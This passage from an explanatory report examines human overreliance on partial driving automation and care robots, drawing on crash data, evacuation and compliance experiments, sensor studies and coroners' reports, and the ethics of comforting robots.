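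Crash records also leave out the failures that drivers catch. The Mountain View driver corrected the same steering error at least twice before it killed him, and neither incident would have appeared in a crash count. If a thousand drivers encounter a fault and 999 correct it, investigators see only the remaining case. They can learn from such cases how supervision fails, but they can't tell how often it fails.

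### Does partial automation raise or lower crash rates?

Comparing crashes per mile can still mislead, because people use automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. If 90% of automated miles are on motorways, the automated rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 40% of manual miles are on motorways, the manual rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. The automated rate is less than half the manual rate, even though the automation prevents no crashes in this example.

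Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found this problem in Tesla's published figures, which implied that Teslas crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot on than with only the car's other safety features. After Goodall allowed for the larger share of motorway driving with Autopilot on, the difference fell to 10%. The remaining 10% could reflect differences in weather, traffic or drivers. Tesla's threshold for counting a crash also made it impossible to compare the figures directly with those for the general public.

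Insurance data avoid some of these problems because insurers record claims in the same way for cars with and without automation. In 2024 the IIHS reported on Nissan and BMW vehicles and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking already did. But a car may have the system without its driver using it, which would hide both benefits and harms in this kind of comparison.

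The best available estimates show no clear decrease or increase in crashes with the automation on, even though drivers look away from the road more. Perhaps steady steering and safe following distances prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes, or drivers look away mostly when traffic is light. The data are too coarse to test these explanations, and an average effect near zero could hide a serious risk in particular places, such as junctions.

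### Names that promise too much

Product names may encourage people to think that a car can do more than it can. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB listed Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot as names that can add to public confusion. It cited a 2019 survey by Eric Teoh of the IIHS, who asked roughly 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe to do with various systems, identified only by name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving.

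The survey is good evidence about first impressions, but most owners learn more about a car than its name. Tesla's manual for the Model X contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and drivers saw a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched Autopilot on. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, so the name alone is unlikely to have misled him.

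Regulators have nevertheless objected to the names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it warned that the name could lead drivers to overestimate the system and trust it too much. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its systems deceptively under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. Nobody has shown that either change made drivers watch the road more.

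### Was a human-like voice involved?

A name such as Autopilot implies something about what a car can do, which is different from giving the car a personality. The NTSB did not name a human-like voice or character as a factor in any of its 23 findings on the Mountain View crash, or in its statements of probable cause for the other three Tesla crashes and the Tempe crash.

Those five crashes are a small sample of older technology. Autopilot used a flashing light, a written message and chimes to prompt the Mountain View driver to hold the wheel, and none of these resembles a person. People can evidently rely too much on a machine that shows no sign of a mind, but these crashes cannot show whether a friendly voice would have made this overreliance worse. Investigators of crashes in newer cars could begin to find out by recovering what the agent said before the crash, along with records of steering,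 braking and where the driver was looking.

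## Do carers and patients follow care robots too readily?

Overreliance on a car mostly means failing to watch it, but with a care robot it can also mean following the robot's instructions, such as taking a tablet at the time it announces. The experiments that researchers cite most often on this question tested whether people would follow a robot they had good reason to doubt, though none of them involved care.

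### A staged fire

Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech reported the best-known of these experiments in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. Participants did not know the purpose of the experiment, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. The robot guided half of them badly. It might enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

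The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

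Thirteen people are too few to show that nobody would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost. Even if one person in five would refuse, about one in every 18 groups of 13 would contain nobody who did. Following was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the robot pointed to a real exit and the hallway people had come through was full of smoke.

The follow-up tests are more worrying because most participants followed a robot that was plainly faulty. In some tests, an experimenter told participants beforehand that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's count for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. All 26 people in the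 main experiment followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have done so too. However, those 16 people were spread over several kinds of failure.

The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Their paper also offered more mundane explanations, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists. Participants may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust*, by contrast, suggests that a sense of danger makes people more willing to shift responsibility to a machine. If so, people would follow the robot at least as readily in a real fire, but they might be more careful if the participants had followed it because they guessed that the fire was staged.

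### Less trust on a screen

People were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in virtual buildings. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports an experiment in which 235 people recruited online tried to get out of a maze against the clock. Those who accepted the robot's help got a guide that went straight to the exit, one that wandered for 90 seconds first, or one that stopped in a corner with no exit. They then decided whether to use it in a second maze. Reported trust was 53% lower when the robot had done badly. People who said they trusted the robot were much more likely to use it (a correlation of 0.745), although trust and reliance often don't go together.

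*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes another simulated evacuation, in which a robot could regain people's trust by apologising or promising to do better. This worked if the robot did it when it next asked for their trust, but not straight after the mistake.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual experiment in which the robot either led people all the way to an exit or directed them to another robot further on. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

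| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that passed people on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, a mistake by the robot reduced the share of participants who followed it by 15 percentage points, and the crowd reduced it by 30. Participants in the Georgia Tech building had only the robot to guide them. A care home is more like the virtual building with the crowd, because a new carer can see whether colleagues act on a robot's alerts. Wagner acknowledges that physical experiments have only sometimes confirmed the virtual ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would do in a real building.

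### A friend's faulty robot

The other well-known experiment took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had 40 people pretend to visit a friend for lunch. The friend was out, so the visitors had to deal with the friend's robot. It worked properly for some of them, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove the wrong way.

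The robot then asked visitors to do four odd things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot, look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it gave them. Visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the one that worked properly, but they were about as likely to do what it asked.

The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* says that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. That can't be a share of the 40 participants, because 35 would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%, but it matches 143 of the robot's 160 requests. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that 27 of the 40 poured the juice. If both figures are right, participants complied with about 97% of the other requests.

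Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply with a robot's requests depended on whether they could undo the effects. People can take letters back out of a bin, but they can't get orange juice back out of a plant's soil. The finding is mildly reassuring for care, since people can't undo swallowing a tablet either. But a patient may not know that a second tablet is dangerous, whereas a visitor can see that orange juice is bad for a plant.

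### Does doing as asked show trust?

In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues report how 40 visitors explained their decisions. Twenty-six gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot mode", such as having followed instructions without questioning them. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally behave this way, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. If people threw away a stranger's letters because they thought the university wanted them to, their compliance is little evidence of whether they trusted the robot.

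Washburn and colleagues offer two further explanations for the results of both experiments. People who have agreed to a small request, such as taking part in a study, are more likely to agree to a larger one. People who are busy following a robot may fail to notice the alternatives. Washburn and colleagues write that only a third of participants in the staged fire noticed the doorway they had come in by.

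In a 2022 experiment by Washburn and colleagues, students followed a remote-controlled delivery robot round a university library. On one route it stopped at an emergency exit, beeped and waited, and nobody opened the door for it. When it nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning. The researchers conclude that participants did not overtrust the robot. However, the robot never asked anyone to open the door, and several participants had no idea what they were meant to do, so their inaction is weak evidence that they would have refused a clear request.

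The Georgia Tech and Hertfordshire results show that people can notice a robot's faults, rate it lower for them, and still do what it asks. A care home that used questionnaires to check whether staff overrelied on a robot could therefore miss the problem. The experiments above don't give a rate at which people follow faulty robots.

### Four o'clock or five o'clock?

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested a situation closer to care. They showed 176 people, aged 41 on average, a video of someone who comes home and talks to a family healthcare robot. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for their medicine, but the person remembers the medicine is due at five. Participants imagined being this person and said what they would do.

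The video had four versions. In the more sociable versions, the robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it talked. In the more transparent versions, it responded to the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and its records, while in the others it only stated the time.

In total, 113 people would have taken the medicine at four and 53 at five. Neither sociability nor transparency made a reliable difference to this choice or to trust in the robot. Of those who chose one of the two times, 74% followed the sociable robot and 62% the less sociable one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 26 percentage points, so sociability could have no effect or quite a large one. Both versions used the same robot, Furhat, which has a face and a voice, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a device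 without either.

Transparency did change how people explained the disagreement. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who saw the more transparent one. People who saw the more transparent robot more often suspected that someone else, such as a partner or child, had changed its settings (35% against 5%). The table shows how these explanations related to people's decisions.

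| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People who gave it | Of these, followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The robot had a fault or wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks or time zone changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as overtrust, because many people followed the robot even though they suspected a fault or interference. But the questionnaire asked for the decision before the reasons, so some people may have thought of a fault only when asked to explain the disagreement.

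It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. Suppose its schedule is right 98% of the time, a healthy adult's memory is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, it is the robot about 72% of the time. If the person's memory is right only 70% of the time, that figure rises to 95%. If a relative's careless edits leave the schedule right only 80% of the time, and the person's memory is right 95% of the time, the figure falls to 17%.

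The video gave no such information, so participants had to guess. They also had to rely on a fictional person's memory instead of their own. Somebody who has taken a tablet at five every day for a year would probably be harder to persuade. The sensible response in real life is to check the packet or ring the pharmacy, but the questionnaire listed only the two times, taking nothing, and "other", which nine people chose.

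### Does a human-like robot win more trust?

Human-like design does seem to raise trust across many kinds of robot. In the meta-analysis of 78 robot studies mentioned earlier (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, *Science Robotics*, 2021), the average effect on trust was 0.73, but the interval around it was wide, so the true average could be much smaller. Human-like design had no consistent effect on how safe people thought the robots were or on how well people performed tasks with them.

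A later meta-analysis, *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots on a standard set of questionnaires. People liked robots more when they were more human-like, at least up to a moderate level. Too few of the studies used very human-like robots to show whether people would find them unpleasant, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. The findings are also about liking, and a resident can like a robot without believing what it says about medication.

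How human-like a robot is may affect professional carers' trust less than other people's. In a 2019 experiment, 102 carers aged 19 to 40 from a nursing home for older people rated potential robot co-workers. Their trust did not differ detectably with how human-like the robot was. If the researchers had split the carers into two equal groups, they would have detected an effect of 0.73 about 95% of the time. The null result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect that large among carers, but it is compatible with one of about 0.3.

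In the experiment, carers who trusted the robot more were more willing to work with it. Their trust was also related to how much they would let it do, from collecting information about a resident's needs to deciding what to do and doing it. These were hypothetical choices about robots the carers had not worked with.

One reason for the difference may be that carers consider what a robot is for. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues surveyed 53 professional carers and 48 older people in Poland after they had spent an hour or more with a humanoid robot. People who found the robot more intelligent, likeable or safe also thought robots more useful for practical help such as reminders. Those who found it more human-like did not reliably think robots more useful for such help, but they did view robots more favourably as company.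 Seeming human-like might therefore make a robot more appealing as a companion without making people more likely to believe its medicine reminders.

We know even less about whether human likeness affects what people do. The robot in the staged fire had arms but otherwise looked little like a person, and everyone in the main experiment followed it. Six years later, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, still listed the robot's human likeness among the influences researchers could only speculate about.

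A human-like cue may also affect people by holding their attention. At one stop in the library experiment, Washburn and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view. About half had noticed it when the robot only made sounds, but nobody had when the robot was more engaging, apparently because it spoke. This is weak evidence, since the speaking version had only five trials. If the effect is real, a carer talking to a robot could miss something in the room without trusting the robot any more than before.

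### What carers say about four robots

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 people with a background in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Everyone watched videos of four robots: one that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed, one that monitors vital signs such as heart rate, and an exoskeleton that helps patients walk. Participants rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7.

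| Robot | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Lifts patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Helps patients walk | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Carers in Mexico and Chile rated every robot more highly than carers in the United States did, but were less likely to say that they would use one. The questions about intention covered the next one or two years, and few carers can plan to use a robot that their employer doesn't own. Carers' intentions therefore differed from their attitudes for a reason unrelated to trust, as Lee and See's account would predict.

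The exoskeleton, which has no face, got the highest overall ratings. The American carers gave their lowest ratings to Robear, a lifting robot with a bear's face. These ratings are weak evidence about the effect of faces, because the robots did different jobs and a lifting robot can drop a patient. The differences in ratings between robots were also small compared with those between people.

In their written answers, carers hoped that robots would lighten their workload and reduce risks. They also worried that the robots might not be dependable, and wanted humans to oversee them. A carer may sincerely want this oversight and still skip a scheduled round after six months without problems, just as drivers who know they must watch the road look away from it.

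Londoño and colleagues also describe a survey of carers for older people in Brazil, in which acceptance of robots was linked more strongly to a heavy workload than to experience of care or of robots. People in the 1993 cockpit simulation missed the automation's failures when they had other tasks to do, so the carers who most welcome a robot may also have the least time to check it.

### What older people say

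The older people in the Polish survey, whose average age was 75, were more positive than the carers. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether a robot should be an older person's assistant, they averaged 4.4 and the carers 4.0. They also found the robot more likeable and more intelligent. If people rely more on a machine that seems competent, older people might depend on the robot more than their carers would. But both groups doubted that older people were ready to interact with robots (2.3 and 2.2).

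This comparison is limited because the carers included students, and the groups differed in education, health and loneliness as well as age. Everyone had also volunteered to meet a robot, which people who dislike the idea are unlikely to do.

In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) studied whether older people can tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one. They had 23 healthy people aged 60 to 80 play a mental game with two similar-looking robots at once. One robot answered accurately and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more inclined to use it, so their trust was reasonably well calibrated when they could compare the two side by side. But many preferred a robot for its looks or because it made human-like mistakes,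 and some took such mistakes as a sign of intelligence.

After the game, participants were also more willing to use robots for other purposes, including sensitive ones related to health. A robot's success in a game is weak evidence that it can manage someone's medicine. This is the poor functional specificity that Lee and See warned about, though participants may just have become less nervous of robots. Sixteen of the 23 had taken part in earlier robot studies, so the participants weren't typical of their age group.

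A human shape can also put older people off. For *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) interviewed 13 older people in a virtual smart home, where devices with the same capabilities reminded them to take medicine and responded to falls. Participants tended to see Amazon's Alexa and a robotic cat as something like pets, but saw humanoid robots as wardens that kept an eye on them. Someone who feels watched might obey a reminder without believing it, or might unplug the robot, and the interviews can't show which is more common.

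### Relatives and people with dementia

This research includes relatives much less often than professional carers, although relatives may be the ones who set up a robot at home and enter the medicine times. They can also rely on it too much from a distance. A daughter who gets a message each evening that her father has taken his tablets may stop asking him about them, even though she can't see whether he swallowed them or put them in a drawer. None of the surveys and experiments described here measured this kind of reliance.

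Dementia makes it harder to learn when a robot can be trusted, because a person has to remember its mistakes and compare what it says with what they know. The usual remedy for overtrust, letting people see the machine fail, may have no lasting effect on someone who forgets the failure by the next day. Following the robot may well be the best policy for such a person, as in the calculation about medicine times, but they then have no way to notice when it is wrong. Salem and colleagues give the example of a faulty robot that repeats a reminder and leads someone with dementia to take the same dose several times.

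Researchers have rarely studied whether people with dementia follow care robots too readily. Giorgi and colleagues excluded people with known cognitive decline, and nobody in the Hertfordshire house study was over 60. Pemberton and colleagues summarise an earlier project by Dosso and others that included 25 older adults, 17 care partners and two people with dementia. That project covered emotions, stigma and design, so it doesn't show whether the two people with dementia would have followed bad advice.

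Someone else therefore has to check the robot on the patient's behalf, and overreliance by that checker matters more than overreliance by the patient. A patient with dementia who accepts every reminder is fairly safe if a carer counts the tablets each evening. If the carer has also stopped checking, nobody is left to notice an error.

### After the first hour

Very few studies have observed how people rely on a robot during weeks or months of real care, and none of the studies described here did. Participants in the Polish survey spent 60 to 90 minutes with their robot, and Londoño's and Wang's participants saw only videos. In the staged fire and the Hertfordshire house, people met the robot only once.

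Short studies could overstate or understate how readily people follow care robots. Some of the Hertfordshire visitors said they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked, and this effect should wear off. But a robot that works well for months gives its users increasing reason to stop checking it, as happens with drivers, and an hour-long study is too short to show this. Salem and colleagues asked in 2015 what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake.

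Such mistakes are hard to catch. If a reminder robot makes a dangerous error once every two years on average, researchers who followed 20 of them for three months would expect to see only two or three errors. They couldn't ethically stand by while a patient took the wrong dose, and if they planted harmless errors instead, they would have to hide this from the staff.

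## What harm can overreliance on a care robot do?

A mistake by a care robot usually does harm only if nobody notices it in time, so the danger depends largely on what carers stop doing once they have the robot. The best-documented cases involve bed sensors, alarm mats and cameras rather than robots, but they are relevant because staff want robots to do the same job. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, nursing assistants hoped for robots that would go from bed to bed, follow residents who try to stand, and warn of falls.

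### A fall that nobody notices

Suppose a care home replaces its hourly night rounds with bed sensors that detect nine in ten falls. Staff reach the resident five minutes after an alert. If the sensors miss a fall, the resident lies on the floor until morning, for four hours on average.

| Night routine | Average time on the floor | Residents who wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rounds only | 30 minutes | None |
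| Sensors only | 28.5 minutes | Up to one in ten |
| Sensors and hourly rounds | 7.5 minutes | None |

Dropping the rounds would leave some residents lying on the floor for hours, which increases the risk of pressure sores and dehydration. A manager who looked only at the averages would not see this harm.

Some homes have made this change. In *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025) studied three Canadian care homes that had put sensors under residents' beds. A nurse who used to open each door every hour said the sensors saved a lot of time. A manager described folding laundry while waiting for notifications on an open laptop. In a staff survey, 76% agreed that the sensors made their work more efficient, but only 54% trusted the notifications. Overloaded Wi-Fi had delayed some alerts, and cleaners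 had knocked sensors out of place when they moved beds. Freeman and colleagues did not measure falls, so we can't tell whether any resident waited longer for help.

Coroners' reports describe individual cases in more detail. A coroner in England or Wales who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever can act on it. Lake (2023), in *Eileen Walsh*, describes the death of a 97-year-old woman with dementia who broke her hip in a Norwich care home. Her care plan required a motion sensor, a pressure mat, hourly checks and a bed lowered at night. On the night of her fall, the bed was not lowered and neither alarm sounded. Staff recorded ten checks but carried out only five. They found her at about 6.15 a.m., when she called for help.

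Neglect contributed to her death, but the inquest did not find that staff skipped checks because they relied on the alarms. Managers knew one carer regularly slept on duty. The case does show that several safeguards can fail together, because a home that doesn't make sure its staff do their rounds may also fail to make sure they switch on the alarms.

Alarms can also work as designed and still miss a fall. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Norma Kyte*, a coroner warned that floor mats much smaller than the bed do not respond when someone gets out beyond their edge. In the case in the BBC's *Windsor care home criticised by coroner over fall death*, the sensor mat triggered seven minutes after the fall, probably because someone coming to help stepped on it. Even a prompt alarm may come too late to prevent a fall. *The role of the physical environment in stroke recovery* examined 22 falls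 in one stroke unit. An alarm alerted staff to four of them, and each time the patient was already on the floor when staff arrived.

It is unclear whether monitoring increases or reduces falls across larger groups. Freeman and colleagues cite a randomised hospital trial in which bed alarms made no significant difference. *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen* (Ellegård and Persson, 2026) compared 282 Swedish municipalities by how much their home care services used cameras, sensors and location alarms. Between 2016 and 2023, falls treated in hospital rose by about 0.5 a year per 100 people over 80 in high-use municipalities, relative to low-use ones. The result was significant only at the 10% level.

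Overreliance probably does not explain most of this difference. An average high-use municipality has about 1,860 residents over 80, so the difference comes to about nine falls a year. Only about 45 people there had a night camera or a location alarm. If they accounted for the whole difference, there would be one additional hospital-treated fall a year for every five users. Nobody counted the users of other sensors, who may account for some of the falls. Ellegård and Persson point out that the technology may help staff discover falls and identify them as the cause of an injury, which would raise the recorded number without anyone falling more often. People with an alarm may also feel safer and take more risks.

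### Cameras in place of checks

The clearest evidence that staff relied too much on monitoring comes from English psychiatric hospitals, some of which use a camera system called Oxevision on their wards. It can measure a patient's pulse and breathing without contact. If a patient stays in the bathroom for more than three minutes, it alerts staff, who must then check in person.

*Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), a coroner's report, describes the death of an 18-year-old patient in July 2022. Somebody reset a bathroom alert, and nobody checked on her for about 50 minutes. Staff had also falsified records of their checks. The coroner was concerned that some staff may have been using cameras "instead of" face-to-face observation, which the cameras were only supposed to supplement.

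Another inquest, which ended in May 2026, concerned a man whom staff had not physically checked for many hours overnight. According to *A long wait for answers*, by the law firm Ison Harrison, they recorded him as asleep when he had already died. The coroner found that some staff were unduly reassured by Oxevision, but also that the man died of natural causes and that earlier intervention would not have saved him. A death can therefore reveal that staff relied far too much on a monitor even if that reliance did not cause the death.

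These cases do not show that wards would be safer without cameras. CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review for England's care regulator, warns that overreliance could lead to unsafe practices, but it also cites a study in which bedroom self-harm fell by 44% on wards with the cameras. The review notes that much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the debate.

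Incident records are also a poor guide to how often monitoring fails. Swedish inspectors at IVO (2020) found that care staff were often unsure when a problem with technology counted as a reportable incident. Some had not reported clients disabling their own alarms or night cameras.

### A wrong or missed dose

A medicine dispenser releases a bag of tablets at eight each morning. The patient takes the bag out, puts it in a drawer and forgets it. The machine records the dose as collected, so the home care service sees no reason to visit. After two weeks, a nurse comes to refill the machine and finds the drawer full of untaken tablets.

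The evidence for this harm comes mainly from interviews. *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a report by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), covers three municipalities that replaced some home visits with medicine dispensers and night cameras. One relative wanted staff to visit once or twice a week to look for unopened medicine bags. A home care worker said that with visits two weeks apart, nobody could know whether patients were taking their medicine. The risk was greatest for people who had no other help from the municipality and no regular contact with relatives.

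Dispensers can also prevent missed doses, because they run on schedule and visiting staff are sometimes late. The interviews can't show which effect is larger.

A carer could also give a wrong dose because of automation bias. Suppose a doctor halves a resident's dose but nobody updates the robot. The robot announces the old dose, and the carer gives it without checking the new prescription. There is no direct evidence from robots, so the closest comparison is with computer systems that advise doctors. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled experiments on such systems and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Carers usually know less about medicines than doctors do, so they might be more likely to accept a robot's mistake. But a carer who has given someone the same tablets for a year may notice a change that a doctor seeing an unfamiliar case would miss.

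### An injury during lifting

A carer who expects a lifting robot to stop if anything goes wrong may start the lift and turn away to straighten the sheets. If the resident's arm has slipped outside the support and the robot keeps lifting, the arm may already be trapped by the time the resident cries out.

The evidence for this path to harm is mostly what care staff fear might happen. Nurses interviewed for *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* worried that a robot could break a patient's bones if the patient's muscles resisted. They also said that a robot turning a patient would not notice or report a wound that a nurse might discover. In *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, Japanese care workers listed machine errors and accidents among the drawbacks.

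Data on falls provide some indirect evidence. Ellegård and Persson summarise a 2025 study by Lee and others that followed Japanese nursing homes over time. Technology that helps residents move was associated with more falls, while monitoring technology was associated with fewer falls at night. Overreliance may explain the first result if staff leave residents alone with a machine. But homes may also buy mobility aids because their residents are becoming frailer, or residents may fall more because they walk more. If they are walking more, some extra falls may be acceptable given the benefit of being able to get about.

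### Fading skills and fewer visits

A carer who has used a lifting robot for two years may no longer remember how to move a resident safely by hand when the battery is flat. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill among plant operators. Carers may also lose practice at noticing when a resident is unwell or upset. Someone who reads breathing rates from a screen has less reason to stand by the bed, where they might see that a resident looks pale or frightened.

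So far, the case that relying on care robots could weaken carers' skills and empathy rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, argue that carers develop skill by dealing with unexpected situations, and empathy by recognising and responding to suffering. If so, a robot that takes over in these situations leaves carers with less practice. A 2025 study by Budzyń and others measured a possible parallel in medicine, using colonoscopies performed without AI assistance at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, and spotting a growth on a screen is different from helping someone out of bed.

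The loss of human contact is easier to observe. A widower's only daily visitor might be the carer who brings his tablets. If he got a dispenser and the carer started coming once a fortnight, the machine might work perfectly, but the municipality would have overlooked the company the visits provided. Staff in the Swedish study described patients who felt worse after losing their visits, and one manager said that such a visit could be a person's only contact all day. None of the clients interviewed said they missed the company, though one relative thought a patient would be better off with visits. People who wanted company may have refused the technology and so never become users.

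Fewer visits can also be an improvement. Night cameras let people sleep without a carer opening the door, and some clients felt their privacy was better protected. The effect on everyone else depends on how the employer uses the time saved. One night camera in the Swedish study saved staff 160 kilometres of driving every night, but the municipalities mostly used the freed time to give the same staff more cases.

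### Do robots save carers work?

Many care robots need looking after, so they free less staff time for the checks and conversations that machines do badly. Trainum, in *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, cites a review of 69 studies, in 27 of which staff had to help operate the robots. Staff in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* complained of having to clean and charge robots, fix faults and teach residents to use them. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes and likewise found that the robots could burden carers. It also found that they were less attentive to residents' needs than human carers.

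The anthropologist James Wright observed the same problem in a Japanese care home that tried three robots. Staff soon stopped using the lifting robot Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. The humanoid Pepper led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. A home that gives up on a robot within days is unlikely to overrely on it, but it also loses any benefit the robot could have brought.

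The Japanese nursing home data are more encouraging. Lee and others found that after homes adopted robots, they tended to employ more staff and keep them for longer, and staff tended to spend more time on tasks that are hard to automate. These are associations, and well-run homes may be better at both introducing robots and keeping staff. The two kinds of evidence also cover different machines. Wright watched staff struggle with robots they had to move or perform beside, while Lee and others found the strongest link with staffing for monitoring equipment, which can stay in place and needs little attention.

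### Comfort and deception

Some philosophers object to human-like care robots even when they work well. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a robot cannot care about anyone, so a resident who feels cared for by one is mistaken. They consider it wrong to give vulnerable people a machine whose benefit depends on that mistake, even if it makes them happy. People with dementia are most at risk of being misled because they may be unable to correct the mistake.

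One reply is that many people enjoy a robot while knowing what it is, much as an audience can cry at a play. John Danaher argued in 2020 that a robot does not deceive anyone just by acting affectionate without having feelings. In his view, the serious deception is a robot that hides what it can do, such as recording a conversation. Defenders can also argue that relief has value whatever its source when a resident is distressed at night and no visitor is available, and that people in the early stages of dementia can say whether they would want a robot later.

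A large trial suggests that comfort may depend less on the illusion than either side assumes. In 2017, Moyle and others compared the robotic seal Paro, the same seal switched off, and usual care among 415 Australian care home residents with dementia. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care, but it outperformed the switched-off seal only in how much residents engaged with it. If a soft toy comforts people nearly as well, a home can often avoid the ethical problem by using one.

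But attachment can also cause problems. One resident in the home Wright studied refused to eat or go to bed without Paro, so staff had to watch over a robot meant to help them. In *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of social robots in real homes and found that researchers had paid limited attention to ethical and legal questions.

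The argument that a resident has consented to a robot is strongest when the resident's false belief about it is harmless. Believing that Paro enjoys being stroked puts a resident in no danger, but a resident who thinks that a friendly talking robot is keeping watch may not press the alarm button after a fall. Agreeing to the robot's company does not mean agreeing to that risk, so staff need to find out what the resident believes the robot will do.

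### Who answers for the mistake?

When a carer gives out the wrong tablets because a robot's list was out of date, several parties may be at fault. The carer may have had a duty to check the prescription. The care home may have left the carer no time to check, and the manufacturer may have designed a screen that does not show when the list was last updated.

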